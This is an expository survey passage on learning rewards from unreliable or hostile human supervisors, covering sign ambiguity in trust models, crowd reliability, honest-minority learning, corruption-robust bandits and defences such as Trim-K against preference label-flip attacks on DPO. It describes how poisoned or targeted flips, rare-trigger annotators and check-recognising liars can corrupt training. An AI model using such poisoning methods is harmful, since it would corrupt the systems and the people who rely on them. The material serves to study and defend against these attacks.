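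Table tennis gives a robot human opponents who want it to lose. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, began with recordings of people playing each other and trained a robot in simulation to return those balls. The robot then played against people, and the system automatically labelled each ball as returned, hit or missed. The researchers added these balls to the training set, where they could give extra weight to the ones the robot had failed to return, and trained it again. They repeated this seven times for rallies over three months, with more than 50 opponents, and performance was still improving at the end. In 29 matches against people it had not played before, the robot beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to all the most advanced ones.

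The opponents couldn't decide whether a ball counted as returned, so their attempts to win exposed real weaknesses. But they did determine which weaknesses the robot could work on. Of the 1,174 fast rally balls in the final dataset, 838 came from the initial recordings and the first cycle, while most of the lobs came from the sixth. The researchers couldn't train a specialist for fast balls, partly because they had too few examples. An opponent who wanted to keep a robot weak could save his best shots for the match that mattered, much as a participant in Duan's game could go easy on weak grips.

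Strong opponents can supply training data that weaker ones don't. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes how the company's table tennis robot, Ace, failed to beat professionals in April 2025. Sony then added shots from those matches, and from later internal matches against professionals, to Ace's training. Between February and April 2026, Ace won matches against seven of the eight professionals it faced. Sony had also enlarged the neural networks, fitted stronger motors, improved the simulator and made the ball detection faster, so the wins don't show how much the added shots helped.

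## What can be learned from a supervisor who may be lying

A supervisor who answers questions helps decide what counts as a success, unlike the people who pulled objects out of Duan's simulated gripper. Her false answers can still be useful. If the technician picks the worse clip every time, a designer who knows this can reverse her answers and lose no information.

Information theory puts a number on this. Take a question with two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. A reply that is right with probability p carries

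1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the reply. A supervisor who is always right provides 1 bit per answer, one who is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits, and one who is right half the time provides none. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so a supervisor who is right 20% of the time also provides 0.28 bits, and one who is always wrong provides 1 bit. A designer who knows each supervisor's accuracy can therefore learn more from one who always lies than from one who is bored and answers at random.

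But the designer usually doesn't know. Suppose the technician is either always right or always wrong, with equal odds, and she answers 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The designer learns nothing from her first answer alone. But if she gives the same answer to the second question, the two true answers must match, whichever kind of supervisor she is. After 100 answers, either her whole list is correct or its opposite is. She has provided 99 of the 100 bits, and the missing one, whether she is right or wrong, determines whether the robot learns to hold mugs or drop them.

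### Reversing everyone at once

Adding more supervisors doesn't supply the missing bit. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, used a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each supervisor k has a trust parameter α_k:

P(k prefers i to j) = σ(α_k × (R_i − R_j))

R_i is the reward of behaviour i, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). A supervisor with positive trust tends to pick the better behaviour, one with zero trust picks at random, and one with negative trust tends to pick the worse.

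Now replace every reward and every trust parameter with its negative. The two minus signs cancel:

(−α_k) × ((−R_i) − (−R_j)) = α_k × (R_i − R_j)

Reversing the sign of every grasp's value and every technician's trust leaves all the probabilities the same. Suppose that a firm grasp is worth 2 and a clumsy one 1, and that three technicians have a trust of 1 and a fourth has −1. Each of the three picks the firm grasp 73% of the time, and the fourth picks it 27% of the time. These percentages would be identical if the grasps were worth −2 and −1 and all four trust values had the opposite sign. The three would then be the liars, and the robot ought to prefer the clumsy grasp. More comparisons can't distinguish these explanations, because both give every answer the same probability.

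Hosseini and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, the data settle almost everything else. Both conditions leave out supervisors whose trust is zero:

- A chain of compared pairs must connect every behaviour to every other.
- A chain of shared comparisons must connect every supervisor to every other. Two supervisors share a comparison if both judged the same pair, and the two behaviours in it differ in reward.

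If both hold, then any two sets of rewards and trust values that give the same probabilities for all the observed comparisons are related by

R′ = aR + b and α′_k = α_k / a

for some number b and some a other than zero. The proof is short. The logistic function always increases, so equal probabilities mean equal products α_k × (R_i − R_j). On the pairs that one supervisor judged, the new reward differences must then be a fixed multiple of the old ones. When two supervisors share a comparison, their multiples must be equal, and the chain of shared comparisons extends this to everyone. Adding up the differences along a chain of behaviours gives the formula.

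The constant b doesn't matter, because only differences in reward affect the choices. Rescaling the trust values so that the largest has size 1 leaves a as either 1 or −1. The data then determine everything except this sign, but training a policy with the wrong sign will push it towards the worst behaviour it can find.

The supervisors' answers have to overlap in some way. If one technician compares only clips 1 and 2 and another compares only clips 2 and 3, each has her own unknown sign, and there are four possible explanations instead of two. Sharing a pair is sufficient but not necessary. If the first technician compared 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, and the second compared 1 with 3, they would have no pair in common, but the first technician's answers would determine the difference that the second judged. In the robot simulations of Hosseini and colleagues, supervisors never judged the same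 pairs, so the theorem doesn't cover those runs, and only a shared neural network connected the answers.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) found the same symmetry in human behaviour generally. It described a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into actions. A planner that always picks the best action for a reward R behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action for −R. For example, a technician who drops a mug may want it broken and pick the best action for that goal, or want it safe and pick the worst.

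According to Armstrong and Mindermann, simplicity is not enough to choose between the explanations. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and argued that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original because adding two minus signs takes very little code. The measure depends on the programming language, so they restricted their argument to languages they consider reasonable. They concluded that choosing between the pairs requires "normative assumptions", which nobody can derive from the observations.

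### How agreement reveals reliability

Statisticians have long known how to estimate people's reliability without knowing the right answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that Dawid and Skene proposed a model in 1979 for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. The general version gives each person a separate probability for every kind of mistake. The simplest version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, gives each person a single probability p of being right. Both versions assume that people's answers are independent given the true answer.

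With two possible answers, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If w stands for 2p − 1, which runs from −1 for someone who is always wrong to 1 for someone who is always right, then

P(1 and 2 agree) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + w₁w₂) / 2

Suppose supervisors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 18%, and 2 and 3 on 26%. Then w₁w₂ is 0.48, w₁w₃ is −0.64 and w₂w₃ is −0.48. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives w₁² = 0.64, so w₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the agreement rates do not determine which. The three supervisors are therefore right either 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 90%.

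This calculation fails badly if supervisors collude. Suppose supervisors 1 and 2 secretly toss one coin for each question and both report the result, while supervisor 3 is honest and right 90% of the time. The first two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third half the time. The only solutions have w₃ = 0, with w₁ and w₂ both 1 or both −1. The designer would conclude that the honest supervisor is guessing and that the other two are either always right or always wrong.

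Later researchers applied the idea to rankings built from comparisons. Crowd-BT (Chen and colleagues, 2013) gives each person a fixed probability q of reporting a Bradley-Terry comparison without reversing it. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead multiplies the difference in scores by each person's accuracy, which can be negative, as in the formula of Hosseini and colleagues. Under Crowd-BT, a person with q at 0.1 still picks the better item at least 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. A person with negative accuracy errs more consistently as the difference in scores grows, which seems a better description of someone who can see the right answer and avoids it. Jin and colleagues also pointed out that changing the sign of all the scores and all the accuracies fits the data equally well but reverses the ranking.

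### Choosing between a ranking and its reverse

Most methods choose the sign by assuming something about the crowd. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions: that every worker, the average worker, or one particular worker is right at least half the time. In the example with three supervisors, the average accuracy is 60% under one explanation and 40% under the other, so the assumption about the average picks the first. Trusting one particular worker also determines the sign, but if the designer trusts supervisor 3, the whole ranking is reversed.

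The assumption that most supervisors are honest is sometimes hidden in an algorithm's starting values. Jin and colleagues gave every user the same positive accuracy at first, and noted that this assumes most users are trustworthy. The algorithm's first estimates therefore follow the majority, which makes the minority look like liars. Hosseini and colleagues' method also needs a reliable majority. When they simulated one reliable supervisor and three who reversed their answers, the learner settled on the reversed reward in all 200 runs.

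Paid crowds may well satisfy this assumption. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites several studies in which the worst workers answered at random rather than adversarially, and random answers don't favour either sign. The assumption seems much riskier for a public chatbot like Tay, whose attackers chose to take part and could recruit others. An honest majority can also be wrong. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) mentions an experiment in which more than 60% of people confidently gave the wrong answer when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

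A designer can use knowledge of the task to determine the sign without assuming anything about the crowd. For example, a designer who knows that a mug shouldn't end up on the floor can reject any reward function that ranks dropping it above holding it. If the two conditions of the theorem hold, that one fact determines the sign for every supervisor and every behaviour. It's harder to find such a fact about the tone of a chatbot's replies.

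The designer can also put this knowledge into a check, a question whose right answer is already known. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the technician is honest and right 90% of the time, and a 30% chance that she reverses her answers and is right 10% of the time. Before any check, the designer can expect her next answer to be right with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If she passes one check, Bayes' rule gives

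P(honest | passed) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

If the supervisor passes the check, her expected accuracy on the next question rises to 0.86, and the information in that answer rises from 0.08 bits to 0.43. If she fails, the probability that she is honest falls to 0.21, so the designer should reverse her answers and can expect the reversed answers to be right 74% of the time.

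Now suppose that she recognises the check, and that even if she is a liar she answers it as carefully as an honest person would. She passes with probability 0.9 either way:

P(honest | passed) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.7

The check has changed nothing, so her expected accuracy is still 0.66. A designer who doesn't realise that she recognised the check will calculate a 0.95 probability that she is honest, and will trust her more without good reason. If a liar recognises half of the checks, a pass raises the probability of honesty to 0.81 and her expected accuracy to 0.75.

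If the answers to be checked are chosen only after they have been submitted, a supervisor can't treat them differently from the rest. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), the manager of a crowd rates a random sample of items after the workers have submitted their own ratings. A supervisor can still avoid detection by lying rarely. If she lies on one question in a hundred and is otherwise always right, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of missing all her lies. An annotator who lies only when a rare trigger phrase appears, as in the attack that Casper and colleagues described, would probably pass nearly all such checks.

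### When most supervisors are dishonest

A learner can learn without an honest majority if it has a few trusted answers. The clearest example is *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017), which assumes that some fraction of the labellers are always right and that the rest may do anything. Suppose that fraction is 40%. If more than 60% of labellers give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, at least one of them must be honest, so the answer is correct. If the larger side has 60% or less, the designer asks an expert and dismisses everyone who was wrong. That single expert answer removes at least 40% of the pool and none of the honest labellers, who then make up at least two-thirds of those remaining.

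When a smaller fraction α of labellers is honest, Awasthi and colleagues need at most 2/α answers from a trusted expert, or ten if α is 20%. This number doesn't grow with the amount of data. Dishonest labellers can do little to defeat the method, because the expert exposes them if they unite behind a wrong answer to a contested question, and they do no damage if they answer correctly to avoid exposure.

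No real annotator is always right, so Zeng and Shen allowed honest workers to make mistakes, with a probability of less than α/16 on any question. If 80% of the workers are hostile, an honest worker must err on fewer than one answer in 80. The annotators that Ghafouri and colleagues studied contradicted themselves much more often than that, so few of them would be likely to meet this limit. Zeng and Shen proved a similar result for workers who mostly answer comparisons, again with a fixed number of trusted answers. Both results assume that every question has a right answer, so they don't cover matters of taste.

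*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies numerical data, where honest people's reports vary around a true average. A fraction α of the reports are honest, and an adversary who has seen them invents the rest. If α is one half, the adversary can submit an exact copy of the honest reports shifted to a different average, and nobody could tell which cluster is real. The learner therefore returns a short list of answers, with a guarantee only that at least one is close to the truth. The paper calls this list-decodable learning, an idea taken from earlier work on clustering.

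It works because fake reports can't be both influential and inconspicuous. Those close to the honest ones barely move the estimate, while those far away form separate clusters. The algorithm starts by giving every report its own estimate and forces all the estimates to lie within a small ellipsoid. Reports that distort the ellipsoid too much are outliers, so the algorithm removes them. It then groups the remaining estimates into clusters and returns one answer for each. For averages, the list has on the order of 1/α entries, and the distance from the best entry to the truth is at most a constant times

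σ × √(log(2/α) / α)

where σ (here a number, not the logistic function) is the largest spread of the honest reports in any direction. Suppose 1,000 people each propose values for 100 settings of a robot, and only a quarter of them are honest. The list would have about four entries, and the formula gives 2.9σ before the constant. If the honest proposals vary independently by σ in each setting, a single one typically lies about 10σ from their average, so the estimate can be much better than any one honest proposal.

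The learner then uses trusted data to select an entry from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model and estimate that choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified reports. For some problems, one is enough. But a verified report can't improve the accuracy of the best entry. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so the final answer also had large errors.

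Charikar and colleagues also admit that their general bound is nearly meaningless for linear classification with the logistic loss. Using the Bradley-Terry model to fit a linear reward function to comparisons involves the same loss, so the bound guarantees little about a reward model trained on comparisons from a mostly dishonest crowd.

Steinhardt and colleagues came closer to the situation of someone who manages paid raters. Each rater scores a random selection of items, and the manager wants to find the best fraction β of them. Reliable raters may be harsh or lenient, as long as they rank the items roughly as the manager would. The other raters can collude with full knowledge of what the reliable ones do. With equal numbers of raters and items, there is a 99% chance of finding a set whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε below that of the best possible set. This requires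 a number of ratings on the order of

1 / (β α³ ε⁴) from each rater, and log(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²) from the manager

Two raters will seldom have scored the same items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it estimates which items each rater would rank highest, under a constraint that favours a small number of distinct patterns of opinion. The reliable raters should then form one large group, and there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. The manager's own ratings show which group to believe. Without those ratings, if fewer than half the raters are reliable, the dishonest ones could behave just like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled, and the two groups would look equally credible.

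The number of ratings needed from each rater and the number needed from the manager don't grow with the size of the crowd, but the number per rater can be very large. If 40% of raters are reliable, half the items count as good, and ε is 0.2, the formulas give about 19,500 ratings from each rater and 160 from the manager, before constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues thought their requirement for raters was probably too high. The formula they hoped for would give about 57 ratings per rater in this example.

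How small can the honest minority be? Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found the exact limit for yes-or-no questions when each person answers r of them at random and honest people err with probability p. The honest fraction must exceed

1 / (2 − 2p)^r

The share of people who are honest must exceed a limit that depends on how many yes-or-no questions each person answers. With one answer each and no honest errors, the limit is one half, the usual honest majority. With ten answers each, it is 1 in 1,024, or about 1 in 357 if honest people err 10% of the time. At or below the limit, dishonest people can make every pattern of answers equally common, and the data may then contain no information. Above it, the true pattern of answers to any ten questions is more common than 1 in 1,024, so the learner can rule out at least one rarer pattern. Doing this for every set of ten questions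 leaves a limited number of broadly different solutions, and the learner can use a fixed number of trusted answers to choose one that is nearly right.

No actual crowd could reach that limit, because the proof needs more than n^r people for n questions with r possible answers each. For 100 questions with ten answers each, that is more than 10²⁰ people. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a more practical guarantee. Honest users who each interact only a few times do nearly as well as if they had excluded every dishonest user, even when manipulators are a large majority. This approach relies on the users' own experience instead of an expert.

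These proofs hold whether or not the other people are lying. Meister and Valiant's main example is a market survey in which full-time students are a small minority. If a company hires a few students to rate some random products, it can use their answers to extract the students' preferences from the whole survey. If it hired from another group instead, the same method would extract that group's preferences. A designer who uses trusted answers to find the honest annotators is likewise choosing whose judgement the system will learn.

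## Guarantees when the number of false answers is limited

A learner with a few trusted answers can cope with a dishonest majority. A designer who has no trusted answers can still prove some guarantees about her system if she assumes that false answers are rare. How rare they must be depends on whether the errors are random or someone chooses them.

### Random errors and chosen errors

In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird considered a learner that has to find the right yes-or-no rule from labelled examples, when chance reverses each label with probability η. A rule that is wrong about a fraction e of cases will then disagree with this fraction of the labels:

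η + e(1 − 2η)

If the noise rate η is 40%, the right rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong in a tenth of cases disagrees with 42%. The right rule still disagrees least, so the learner can find it by counting disagreements over enough examples. This works for any noise rate below one half, but the number of examples in the guarantee grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is 25 times as large at 40% noise as with no noise.

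Kearns and Li replaced chance with an opponent in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). The opponent supplies some share of the examples and can attach any label to any case. No learner can guarantee an error below ε if that share is at least

ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9%.

The proof constructs a case in which two rules fit the data equally well. Suppose two rules for judging grasps agree about everything except wet mugs, which make up 10% of cases. Out of 1,100 examples, 1,000 are genuine, and 100 of those show wet mugs with the correct label. The opponent supplies the other 100, all of them wet mugs with the wrong label. Whichever rule is true, the learner sees 100 wet mugs marked good and 100 marked bad. It has to guess, and a wrong guess means an error of 10%. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

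A supervisor who can choose which true answers to reverse needs even fewer false answers. If 100 of 1,000 genuine answers concern wet mugs, she only has to reverse 50 of them, 5% of the total. Guarantees against errors that the supervisor chooses therefore include a term that grows with the number of false answers.

### Comparisons that arrive one at a time

In a dueling bandit, a learner repeatedly picks two options and a supervisor says which is better. In the contextual version, the learner first sees a situation, such as the object on the table. Its regret for the round is the sum of the two differences in reward between the best option and each option it picked.

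In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) let an adversary see both options and the true answer before deciding whether to flip it. This fits a hostile supervisor, who always sees the pair she is judging. She can flip at most C answers over T rounds. The reward of each option is a weighted sum of d known features, and a link function, such as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference in reward into the probability that one option is preferred to the other.

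Careless answers don't have to count against C, as long as the designer knows how common they are. If 10% of answers are coin tosses, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, she can replace the logistic function σ(x) with 0.05 + 0.9σ(x), which still meets the method's conditions.

A flip does most harm where the learner has little other evidence. The first comparison of two wrist angles determines what it believes about wrist angles, while the thousandth hardly matters. The method of Di and colleagues therefore gives each answer a weight

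w = min(1, cap / u)

where u is the learner's uncertainty about the difference between the two options, given its earlier comparisons. The cap is √d / C, leaving aside a factor for the slope of the link function.

With ten features and a budget of 100 flips, the cap is 0.032. Suppose that u for one feature starts at 1 and falls as 1/√(1 + W), where W is the total weight of earlier answers about that feature. The first answer then gets a weight of 0.032. Answers get full weight once W reaches about 1,000, which takes roughly 1,900 comparisons. Honest early answers lose influence too, so the learner learns more slowly at first.

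The weights prevent any single flip from moving the estimate by more than the cap, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty. All C flips together can move it by at most √d. Randomness in honest answers already causes an error of about that size, so the learner's margin of error stays of the same order as it would be without an adversary. The learner then picks the pair with the highest total estimated reward, plus a bonus for pairs whose difference is still uncertain. With high probability, its regret is at most of the order of

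d√T + dC

ignoring constants, logarithms and the slope of the link function.

With 10 features and 1,000,000 rounds, this bound is 10,000 + 10C. A thousand false answers, or one in a thousand, would double it from 10,000 to 20,000. A labeller who gives 1% of the answers and reverses them all supplies 10,000 false answers, which makes the corruption term 100,000. Adding the two terms is still a big improvement on some earlier methods for numerical rewards, whose bounds multiplied C by √T. With a thousand false answers, a bound of dC√T would be 10 million, which is more than the 4 million the learner can lose at most if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

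These figures show how the loss grows, but they aren't forecasts. With the constants and logarithms from the proof, a logistic link function and 95% confidence, the bound for the same example is about 6 million even if nobody lies. That is more than the learner could lose, so the guarantee becomes informative only over longer runs.

No algorithm can avoid the dC term. Suppose there are ten grasps, one worth 0.25 and the others worth nothing, and the adversary knows which one is good. Whenever the good grasp appears in a pair, she replaces the answer with a coin toss, and she stops after C such pairs. Until then, every answer the learner receives looks like a coin toss. The learner compares two grasps per round, so in its first 2,500 rounds it can try at most five of them a thousand times each. If C is 1,000 and the good grasp is one it has tried fewer than a thousand times, the learner still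 has no evidence for it and has already lost at least 1,000. Doubling either the number of grasps or C doubles this loss.

A small slope in the link function makes the general bound much larger. If rewards range from −2 to 2, the largest possible difference is 4, where the logistic curve has a slope of about 1/57, so both terms of the bound carry a factor of about 57. Di and colleagues designed a second algorithm for the logistic case that removes this factor from the term that grows with √T. The factor remains in the corruption term because the adversary can save her flips for comparisons with an obvious answer.

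The designer also has to decide how many false answers to allow for without knowing how many there will be. If she allows for at least that many, the bound holds with her figure in place of C, but if she allows for too few, the learner may lose a constant amount in every round. According to Di and colleagues, earlier work on bandits proved that no algorithm can be nearly optimal with honest feedback and also keep its average loss shrinking once the number of false answers is well above √T. A designer with a million comparisons can therefore allow for about 1,000 false answers without weakening her guarantee much. To protect herself against one hostile labeller in a hundred, she has to allow for 10,000, and then she gets the weaker guarantee even if everyone is honest.

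### Errors that fade, and losses in the worst cases

People often get better at judging what they want as they use a system. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, asked whether this makes learning easier. In their model, the supervisor misperceives the difference in value between two options, and in round t the misperception is at most a constant times

t^(ρ − 1)

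where ρ is between 0 and 1. A smaller ρ means that the errors fade faster. Unlike a flip, a small misperception only slightly changes the probability of each answer.

Even when the learner knows ρ, its regret can be at least on the order of d·max(√T, T^ρ), and the proposed algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors. Suppose ρ is 0.75 and the constant is 1. The misperception falls to 0.1 by round 10,000 and to about 0.03 by round 1,000,000. But when T is 1,000,000, T^0.75 is about 31,600 and √T is only 1,000, so these shrinking errors still dominate the bound. A learner near the best option must distinguish between options of almost equal value, and a misperception of 0.03 can be enough to hide the difference.

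This lower bound has the same form as the ones for arbitrary flips, if C is the total amount of corruption. Cheng and colleagues take this match only as a hint that fading errors are no easier than arbitrary ones, because their learner chooses from a continuous range of options whose values form a smooth peak, while the rewards in Di's setting are linear. They leave open whether arbitrary corruption is harder in their setting.

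False answers can cost more when the designer cares about rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measured a policy by its average return in the worst fraction α of runs, a quantity called conditional value-at-risk. They used the same kind of weighting to limit the influence of each flip, and their main result is a regret of the order of

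d√(T/α) + dC/α

again leaving out the link function. If only the worst 5% of runs count, the honest term grows by a factor of 4.5 and the corruption term by a factor of 20.

The difference arises because an adversary can target the worst runs with false answers. Suppose a robot drops the mug in 5% of its runs, and false answers make a dropped mug look one point better than it is. That raises the ordinary average by 0.05, but it raises the average over the worst 5% of runs by a full point. Random errors spread over all the runs instead of concentrating on the worst ones.

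In a small simulated task with 6,000 episodes and 20 flips, the weighted method lost between 2,603 and 2,700 on average under four kinds of attack. A robust method without the weights lost about twice as much. A third method, which assumed that everyone was honest, sometimes lost less than the robust ones because its margin of error was smaller and it wasted less time exploring. But with 80 flips and a known environment, the true reward fell outside that margin at some point in each of the ten trials. A guarantee may therefore mean worse performance, at least over short runs.

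### Datasets collected in advance

A learner with a fixed dataset can't ask for another comparison when an answer looks doubtful. The usual model assumes an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and change up to a fraction ε of it, both clips and answers. Mandal and colleagues developed methods for a single learner in this setting. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier results and extends the theory to several learners that affect one another.

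One way to estimate the reward is trimmed maximum likelihood. The learner fits a Bradley-Terry model, drops the fraction ε of answers that are least probable under the model, and refits it to the rest, repeating until the fit stops changing. Any false answers that remain must be fairly plausible under the fitted model, which limits how much they can distort it. The learner then considers every reward function within the guaranteed distance of its estimate and chooses a policy using low estimates of the reward it would receive.

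These guarantees depend on the dataset covering the right behaviour. Suppose a robot's reward depends on its speed and the height of its grip, and an attacker can change 1% of 10,000 comparisons. If all the pairs differ in both features, 100 false answers make little difference. If only 150 pairs differ in speed, the attacker can reverse the answers to 100 of them and make the learner prefer the wrong speed. The theory measures coverage with a matrix, the average outer product of each pair's feature difference with itself, which shows how much the compared pairs vary in each direction. Uniform coverage means this variation exceeds some positive number in every direction. The learner also needs enough data about each step of the task to predict what its actions will do.

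With uniform coverage, the error can be almost proportional to ε, which is the best possible rate. With weaker coverage, the known methods achieve an error proportional to √ε. For 1% corruption, this means an error of 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring other factors. According to Nika and colleagues, Mandal's team first obtained a rate of ε^(1/4), or 0.32 in this example, and then improved it to √ε with a different optimization method. Weaker coverage makes the problem harder because a cautious learner must consider many possible reward functions, while the coverage assumption concerns only the true one.

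The dataset must cover more when there are several agents than when there is one. If two delivery robots share a pavement and each has its own rewards, a good outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither robot could do better by changing its behaviour alone. To recognise an equilibrium, the learner must know what each robot would gain by deviating, so the dataset has to cover these deviations as well as the equilibrium itself. Nika and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the total gain available to n agents from deviating from the learned behaviour is at most of the order of n√ε. With uniform coverage, the bound is again almost proportional to ε.

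Both algorithms are too slow for large problems because finding an equilibrium is intractable. A faster version keeps the √ε rate but finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal can coordinate the agents and no agent gains by deciding, before seeing the signal, to ignore it.

The factors that multiply √ε are also large. With two agents, ten features, ten steps and 1% corruption, the bound is about 356 before constants and coverage terms, but under the paper's limits on rewards, the two agents could gain at most about 126 in total by deviating.

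### Deleting the most influential comparisons

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a simpler defence for DPO. It studies a log-linear policy, in which a fixed network turns each prompt and reply into a list of features, and training changes only the weights θ on those features. For a pair of replies, let v be the features of the preferred reply minus those of the rejected one. Let z be the difference between the replies' implied scores, and β the DPO parameter that scales those scores.

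An honest answer pushes θ along v with strength β(1 − σ(z)). If someone flips the answer, the push is in the opposite direction with strength βσ(z). The two strengths always add up to β, so a flip shifts the gradient by

βv

whatever the policy has learned so far. With β at 1, the weights of 0.05 and 0.95 in the earlier DPO example add up to 1, and so do the two weights of 0.5 when the policy is undecided.

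Before training starts, the designer can therefore calculate how much harm a flipped answer could do. The impact score of a pair is s = β × (length of v). Flipping the answer reverses the direction of v but doesn't change its length, so she can calculate the score without knowing whether the answer is true. Two nearly identical replies have a score close to zero, so it hardly matters which one the supervisor picks.

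Trim-K ranks the pairs by impact score, deletes the K highest and trains on the rest. It makes no attempt to find the false answers. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the one at rank r, for r up to K, a weight of

e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, as in the main experiment, the top pair has a weight of 0.09, the pair at rank 24,000 has 0.30, and the pair at rank 48,000 has almost 1.

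### What the Trim-K theorem guarantees

The theorem compares training on the attacked and trimmed data with training on all the data and no false answers. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K largest scores, and δ the next largest score after those. For any set of up to K flips, the two gradients differ by at most

trimming bias + Kδ / (N − K)

The trimming bias is the change that deleting the pairs would cause even if every answer were honest. The other term covers flips that survive the trimming, none of which can have a score above δ. Since the designer can't calculate the bias without the true answers, Yang and colleagues also give a limit on it that depends only on the scores:

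(Kδ + S) / N

Substituting this gives a complete bound that she can calculate:

(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

But without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N. The calculable bound is S/N plus two terms that can't be negative, so it is never below the undefended worst case, and equals it only if every remaining pair has a score of zero.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1.5 and the rest have 0.5. An attacker with 100 flips can shift the undefended gradient by at most 0.15, while the bound for Trim-K is 0.256. If the deleted pairs had the same average gradient as the whole dataset, the trimming bias would be zero and the original bound would be 0.056. So trimming may help a lot, but the designer can't establish this from the scores.

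The theorem bounds how far an attacker can push a trimmed learner, but it doesn't show that trimming makes the learner safer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't rank the methods, so the case for Trim-K has to come from experiments.

A further theorem converts the difference in gradients into a difference in the trained weights by dividing it by the curvature of the training objective. The logistic function flattens as the scores move apart, so the curvature could shrink towards zero. To prevent this, the theorem assumes that training stays within a fixed distance of the starting weights. Even then, with β at 1 and the 384 features of the main experiment, the curvature can't exceed about 1/384, so the theorem multiplies any error in the gradient by at least roughly 384.

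### How Trim-K performed

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons of Reddit replies, and the attacks flipped 30% of them. The researchers measured how far each trained policy was from the policy that ordinary DPO learned from honest data, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence over 100 candidate replies per prompt. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it doesn't measure whether the replies were good.

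One attack flipped pairs at random, and another flipped the pairs with the highest impact scores. A targeted attack aimed for a policy on the opposite side of the starting point from the honest one, by flipping pairs whose constant shifts added up to almost exactly what was needed to make training settle there. The researchers also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
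|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Random-noise correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K's best result is little evidence of the method's value, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes, so the remaining data was entirely honest. When the researchers deleted the same pairs from honest data, the distance was also 0.018.

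Against the targeted attack, trimming did worse than no defence. It deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs, about 20,000, along with about 28,000 honest answers that had been among the most influential. The penalty reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming then reduced it to 0.118. But the penalty also moves the policy by 0.069 when there is no attack.

The last row of the table repeats the contrast between Angluin and Laird's random errors and Kearns and Li's errors chosen by an adversary. The method in that row corrects for random flips at a known rate, and it was easily the best when the flips were random. Random noise dilutes what the method learns from each answer, so the method amplifies it to compensate. At a noise rate of 30%, each flip shifts the gradient 2.5 times as far as in ordinary DPO, which also gives a targeted attacker 2.5 times the effect.

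Smaller experiments with the targeted attack covered three datasets and four attack sizes. Trimming without the penalty was worse than ordinary DPO in 11 of the 12 combinations and tied in the other. With the penalty, both versions of trimming beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the answers. At 5%, both versions moved the policy at least twice as far from the honest one as the attack did by itself. A designer who expects only a few hostile labellers might therefore do better without a defence.

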